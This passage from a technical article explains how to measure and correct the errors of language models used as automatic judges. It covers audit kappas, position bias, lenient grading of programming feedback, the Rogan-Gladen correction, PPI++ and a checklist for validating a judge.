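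| Judge | MT-Bench agreement, without ties | MT-Bench kappa | JudgeBench kappa | RewardBench kappa | Position bias | Test-retest reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.511 (1) | 0.841 (2) | 0.898 (1) | 0.038 | 0.977 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.489 (2) | 0.875 (1) | 0.879 (4) | 0.004 | 0.958 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.465 (5) | 0.283 (20) | 0.769 (17) | 0.057 | 0.954 |
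| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.5% | 0.437 (14) | 0.578 (12) | 0.817 (13) | 0.125 | 0.988 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 82.8% | 0.430 (17) | 0.715 (5) | 0.834 (10) | 0.020 | 0.888 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 0.406 (18) | 0.289 (19) | 0.616 (21) | 0.192 | 0.992 |

The judges' rankings changed with the benchmark. Eleven of the 21 judges moved by at least four places, and Llama 3.3 70B moved the most, from 5th on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked in the top three on every benchmark.

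Ranks on MT-Bench mean little, because all 21 kappas lie between 0.376 and 0.511. Llama ranked 5th with a kappa only 0.035 higher than that of Minimax, which ranked 17th. On JudgeBench the kappas range from 0.271 to 0.875, so Llama's low rank reflects a real weakness. The benchmarks also test different skills, since MT-Bench measures how well a judge matches people's preferences and JudgeBench measures how well it finds the correct answer. Developers therefore learn more from labelled examples of their own task than from a judge's rank on a public benchmark.

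The judges may also do better in ordinary use. To compare all the judges on similar terms, Norman and colleagues switched off or limited the built-in reasoning of most models that have it.

### Does 85% agreement mean a kappa of 0.48?

Norman and colleagues warn that a judge with 85% agreement on MT-Bench has a kappa of only about 0.48. They explain the difference by chance agreement of about one third, since the judge can choose A, B or a tie. But that would give a much higher kappa:

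(0.85 − 1/3)/(1 − 1/3) = 0.78.

Agreement of 85% gives a kappa of 0.48 only if chance agreement is 71%, which requires one verdict to be far more common than the others.

The more likely explanation is that the two figures cover different comparisons. The 85% leaves out every comparison that people called a tie. The paper doesn't specify whether kappa leaves them out too, but it describes MT-Bench as having three labels. If chance agreement is one third, a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to an agreement of

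1/3 + 0.48 × 2/3 = 65%.

That is close to the 66% that Zheng and colleagues reported for GPT-4 with ties included. Agreement falls when ties are included because model judges rarely choose them. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 labeled only 4.25% of single-turn comparisons as ties.

On MT-Bench, about 20 of the 37 points between 85% agreement and a kappa of 0.48 come from including ties, and the other 17 come from correcting for chance. The advice to report kappa is still sound. RewardBench has no ties, and the preferred answer comes first about half the time, so chance agreement is about 50%. GPT-4o's agreement of 88.3% should give a kappa of 0.77, close to the 0.745 that the audit reports.

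Balanced labels lower chance agreement. Two raters who label at random agree 33% of the time if three labels are equally common, and 66% if one label makes up 80% of labels and the others 10% each. The paper also attributes the large gap on MT-Bench to balanced labels, mistakenly claiming that they raise chance agreement.

### How a judge can be repeatable and biased

In an audit by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge and also had the most position bias. They measured repeatability as Krippendorff's alpha between three to five identical runs at a temperature of 0. Identical runs don't reveal position bias, because a judge that favours one position will favour it again in every run. When they swapped the order of the answers, Qwen's verdict changed on 18.9% of MT-Bench pairs and 36.7% of JudgeBench pairs.

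Minimax M2.7 changed its verdict almost as often on MT-Bench (18.1%) but had a position bias of only 0.020, so its changes must have gone in both directions. Some of the changes were probably random, because its verdicts were the least repeatable of the 17 judges in this test.

The size of Qwen's bias is less certain than its rank. The audit defines position bias as the distance between the first position's share of wins and 50%. Without ties, this distance can't exceed half the flip rate, or about 0.095 for Qwen, but the published figure is 0.192. The published figures may be twice the distance, or they may count ties, which lower the first position's share even for a fair judge.

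The audit's near-zero figures for length bias don't prove that a judge treats length correctly. The audit correlated the verdict with the difference in length, without using the human votes. If the longer answers on MT-Bench were often better, a fair judge would often prefer them, and the correlation would be positive.

### Judges that accept almost everything

In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), model judges approved nearly every comment they graded, good or bad. In the study, 14 models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Each model then judged the feedback from all 14, labelling every comment valid or invalid. A comment was invalid if, for example, it suggested a wrong fix or referred to code that wasn't in the program.

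Experts labelled the comments from six of the models. Labelling the comments from five of them took about 200 hours. The experts found 453 invalid comments among 5,973, or 7.6%. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but caught fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. More than a quarter of the invalid comments got past all 14 judges.

The research group's own summary, AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, applies both percentages to all 14 models, but there was at least one exception. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 53.5% of the invalid comments and accepted only 83.8% of the valid ones. The table compares it with a judge at exactly 96% and 25%, and with one that accepts everything. The last three columns follow from the two rates and the 7.6% of comments that were invalid:

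| Judge | Valid comments accepted | Invalid comments caught | Agreement with people | Cohen's kappa | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 0% | 92.4% | 0 | 0 |
| Typical judge | 96% | 25% | 90.6% | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.8% | 53.5% | 81.5% | 0.22 | 0.37 |

Youden's J is the sum of the first two columns minus 1. It is 0 for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to quality and 1 for a perfect judge. Unlike kappa, it doesn't depend on how common bad answers are.

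A developer who looked only at agreement would choose the judge that accepts everything. Kappa is about the same for the typical judge and Gemini, while J is higher for Gemini. The better choice depends on whether missing a bad comment is worse than rejecting a good one.

The leniency may partly come from the task. The prompt attributed the feedback to a teaching assistant, although it warned that some comments might be invalid. To catch a wrong comment, the judge also had to work out what the student intended and what the code did. Judges on other tasks make the opposite mistake, as in the essay experiments, so developers can't assume a judge will be lenient.

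### From the judge's pass rate to the true one

A judge's pass rate includes both the good answers it accepts and the bad answers it accepts by mistake. Suppose a judge accepts 96% of good answers and 75% of bad ones. If a model writes 600 good answers and 400 bad ones, the judge accepts 576 of the good answers and 300 of the bad ones, so it reports a pass rate of 87.6% when the true rate is 60%.

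In general, let t be the true pass rate, a the share of good answers that the judge accepts, and b the share of bad answers that it catches. The observed pass rate p is

p = a · t + (1 − b)(1 − t).

With a = 0.96 and b = 0.25, this becomes p = 0.75 + 0.21t:

| True pass rate | Pass rate according to the judge |
|---|---|
| 0% | 75.0% |
| 60% | 87.6% |
| 80% | 91.8% |
| 100% | 96.0% |

A true improvement from 60% to 80% looks like a gain of 4.2 points. In the programming feedback, experts rated 86.5% of GPT-4's comments and 95.4% of Claude Opus 3's as valid. A judge with these error rates would rate 93.2% and 95.0% as valid, shrinking Opus's lead from 8.9 points to 1.9.

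Solving the equation for t gives the correction:

t = (p + b − 1)/(a + b − 1).

For the model with 600 good answers, the formula gives (0.876 + 0.25 − 1)/0.21 = 60%. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for medical screening tests, which also miss some cases and raise false alarms. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for model judges.

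Nobody knows a and b in advance, so the correction still needs human labels to estimate them. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows how to do this with answers that both people and the judge have labelled. The estimate of a is the share of the good answers that the judge accepted, and the estimate of b is the share of the bad answers that it rejected.

### Why the corrected rate is uncertain

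The correction divides by Youden's J. When J is 0.21, this multiplies any error in the numerator by almost five. If the judge's pass rate is one point too high by chance, the corrected rate will be nearly five points too high.

Lee and colleagues give a formula for the total uncertainty. With n judged answers, and human labels for m₁ good answers and m₀ bad ones, the standard error is approximately

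√( p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² · b(1 − b)/m₀ + t² · a(1 − a)/m₁ ) / J.

The first term inside the root comes from the limited number of judged answers, and the other two from the limited number of human labels. Judging more answers is cheap but reduces only the first term.

In one of their examples, about 200 human labels are enough for a 95% confidence interval less than 10 points wide. But the judge in that example passes 30% of all answers and 30% of bad ones, so the corrected pass rate is 0%. The interval is narrow partly because it can't extend below zero. If the same judge passed 70% of answers, 200 labels would give an interval about 17 points wide, even with an unlimited number of judged answers.

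Bad answers may also be rare. A random sample of 200 comments from the Singapore study would contain only about 15 invalid ones, too few for a useful estimate of b. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten good and ten bad answers first, then collecting more of whichever kind adds most to the uncertainty. A developer could create more bad answers by inserting mistakes into good ones, but a judge may catch planted mistakes more easily than natural ones.

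The correction works better when J is high. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a model judged whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. It correctly labelled 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, for a J of 0.84. The researchers calculated confidence intervals by redrawing the data and both error rates at random 10,000 times and repeating the correction each time. Even this judge labels 3.2% of dissimilar pairs as similar, so if it labels 3% of all pairs as similar, the true figure could be zero.

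### Starting from the human labels instead

Another method, PPI++, starts with the average human label and uses the judge to adjust it. People label a random sample of the tested model's answers, and the judge grades both the sample and a much larger set:

estimate = people's pass rate on the sample + λ × (judge's pass rate on the large set − judge's pass rate on the sample).

If the judge passes a larger share of answers in the large set than in the sample, the sample was probably a little worse than average, so the formula raises the estimate. The weight λ depends on how well the judge's verdicts track the human labels. With a very poor judge, λ is close to zero and the estimate is close to the human average.

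The next table shows the half-width of the 95% confidence interval when the true pass rate is 60%, with 200 human labels and 1,000 judged answers. The correction uses 100 labels for good answers and 100 for bad ones, while the other methods use a random sample of 200.

| Method | Judge accepts 96% of good answers, catches 25% of bad ones | Judge accepts 90% of good answers, catches 90% of bad ones |
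|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±6.8 points | ±6.8 points |
| Correction by error rates | ±21.8 points | ±6.5 points |
| PPI++ | ±6.5 points | ±4.7 points |

With the lenient judge, the corrected rate could be anywhere from 38% to 82%, so the developer would do better to ignore the judge and average the human labels. With the better judge, the correction is about as precise as the human labels alone, and PPI++ is clearly more precise.

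A developer who corrects by error rates can measure a and b once and reuse them, provided that they stay the same, whereas PPI++ needs new human labels for every model. Lee and colleagues show that, under that condition, the correction remains valid even if the new answers are much better or worse than the labelled ones.

### When error rates differ between models

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when a judge's error rates differ between models. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions with known answers, and Gemma was right 4.8 points more often. One of the judges, Mistral Large, was much better at grading Qwen (J of 0.38) than Gemma (0.09). These are the estimates of Gemma's lead:

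| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with the same error rates for both models | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The uncorrected verdicts put the wrong model ahead, and correcting them with shared error rates made this mistake much worse. Using separate error rates removed the false certainty but left an interval too wide to use. PPI++ put the right model ahead, but it overstated the lead and its interval missed the true value.

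Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model before sharing error rates. This check can reveal a problem but can't rule one out. On maths questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and their difference in J could have been due to chance, but the correction with shared error rates still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Self-preference is one reason to expect error rates to vary between models, since a judge may miss more mistakes in answers from models related to it.

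If the error rates are the same for every model, a developer who only wants a ranking doesn't need the correction. In that case p rises with t as long as J is above zero, so the model with the higher observed rate is the better one. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, proved that this holds for two verdicts but generally fails for three or more.

Suppose "correct" earns 1 point, "partial" 0.5 and "incorrect" 0, and a judge always mistakes partial answers for correct ones. Half of model X's answers are correct and half incorrect, so its true score is 0.5. Model Y has 80% partial and 20% incorrect answers, so its true score is 0.4. The judge gives X 0.5 and Y 0.8, which reverses the ranking even though it treats both models alike. The counts don't reveal the error, because a perfect judge would produce the same ones if 80% of Y's answers really were correct.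 A developer who adds a middle verdict therefore needs human labels to check how the judge uses it.

### Answers that fit more than one verdict

All these corrections assume that each answer has one right label. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies cases where people can reasonably accept more than one.

Suppose ten people have to label a sarcastic comment "toxic" or "not toxic". Four choose "toxic" and six choose "not toxic", so the majority label is "not toxic". But three of those six would also have accepted "toxic". If the instructions had let people mark every label they found reasonable, seven of the ten would have marked "toxic". A judge that answers "toxic" is counted as wrong against the majority label, although most of the raters would accept its answer.

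The judge that agrees most often with single human labels may be a poor choice when more than one label is reasonable, especially if people and the judge settle such cases differently. For example, people may give a comment the benefit of the doubt when the judge doesn't. The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks. Choosing a judge by its agreement with single labels led to results up to 31% worse than choosing it by the sets of labels that people found reasonable.

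That 31% is the largest difference, and the usual method doesn't always fail. The first version includes a case study on toxic comments that had only single labels, so the researchers had to assume what share of people who didn't choose "toxic" would have accepted it. When they assumed 20% or less, choosing by ordinary agreement gave the best judge. At 30%, it gave a judge that matched people's decisions on 55% of comments, while another matched them on 84%. A developer can measure this share instead of assuming it by having people mark all reasonable labels on a small sample.

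Having several people rate each answer also helps in choosing a judge. In Guerdan and colleagues' simulations, using three ratings per item instead of one improved that choice more than changing the measure of agreement did. Decisions made from a single rating differed from those of the whole population on 30% of items.

He and colleagues group items by how much people agree on them. Within each group, they compare the judge with the panel, and one person with the rest of the panel. A developer can then see whether the judge does badly on clear cases, where its mistakes are hard to excuse, or only on disputed ones.

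### Combining and recalibrating judges

Averaging several judges reduces random errors but not the errors that they share. Jain and colleagues compared several ways of combining their 14 judges, using the largest error in the estimated share of valid comments for any of the six labelled models:

| Method | Largest error |
|---|---|
| Worst single judge | 17.6 points |
| Majority vote | 14.8 points |
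| Majority vote, after repairing unreadable output | 4.8 points |
| Invalid if at least 4 of the 14 judges object, after the same repairs | 2.8 points |

Unreadable or missing verdicts caused much of the majority vote's error. They made up 9.7% of all verdicts before the repairs and 3.5% afterwards. Even the repaired vote was only slightly better than using no judge and assuming that every model's feedback was valid 92.4% of the time, which would have given a largest error of 5.9 points.

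Letting four judges overrule the other ten worked better than a majority vote because objections were rare. It still caught only 30.9% of invalid comments, compared with 19.2% for the majority vote. The researchers chose the number four using human labels, so this method needs labels too.

Their most accurate method uses the equation for p and human labels for some of the models to estimate the error rates of all 14 judges and the true pass rates of all 14 models together. Its largest error was 15.8 points with no labelled models. It matched the best vote with one labelled model, and its error fell to 1.2 points with five. Using five left only one labelled model for each test, so the 1.2 points is an average over single models and isn't directly comparable with the 2.8 points above, which is the largest of six errors.

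*VoirDire* (Shin and Sala, 2026) tries to find the biases that a panel of judges shares. Shin and Sala rewrite answers to change features that shouldn't matter, such as formatting or wordiness, but keep the content the same. If several judges raise their scores together after such a change, the method gives less weight to that shared pattern.

The researchers tested the method on 12 data sets with panels of 11 or 20 small open models. On Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops, its average error was 0.508, which is 26.8% lower than the best existing method's 0.694. On the other five scoring tasks, the reduction was only 2.5% to 4.9%. On tasks with two possible verdicts, the largest gain in accuracy was 5.3 points, from 60.5% to 65.8% on a newer version of RewardBench, and on one data set the method did slightly worse than an existing method. Creating the rewrites requires no human labels, but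 the researchers used labelled examples to choose which kinds of rewrite to include and how strongly to correct for them.

A developer with a single judge can recalibrate its scores. In *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025) treat a judge's underlying score as a scaled version of the human score plus the effects of features such as length. They use a small set of human labels to estimate these effects, then subtract the effects from the judge's score. This brought six judges' scores closer to human ratings on two benchmarks.

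Their method corrects a judge only where it differs from people. If people also prefer longer answers, the method keeps that preference, whereas AlpacaEval's correction removes the whole effect of length.

### Checking a judge before use

A developer can combine these methods into a short check:

1. Take a random sample of answers from every model under test. Have at least two people, and preferably three, label each answer without seeing the judge's verdict. Let them mark every verdict that they find reasonable.
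2. Calculate Cohen's kappa between the judge and people, counting ties and middle verdicts, and compare it with the kappa between two people. Look at clear and disputed answers separately.
3. Measure how many good answers the judge accepts and how many bad ones it catches, separately for each model. With 100 bad answers, the second rate is accurate to within about 10 points. If the sample contains too few bad answers, collect more.
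4. Run the judge at least three times on the same prompts, without reusing stored responses. If it compares pairs, swap their order as well.
5. If the judge catches few bad answers, improve its prompt or replace it, then test it on new labels. If no better judge is available, report the average of the human labels. If its error rates are good but differ between models, use PPI++ with separate labels for each model. Share error rates between models only if they are similar, and avoid naming a winner when the corrected scores are close.
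6. Publish the uncorrected and corrected pass rates with their confidence intervals, the judge's error rates and the number of human labels.
7. Repeat the check after any change to the judge, its prompt or the kind of answers it grades. Providers sometimes update a model without changing its name, so relabel a small sample from time to time even if nothing seems to have changed.
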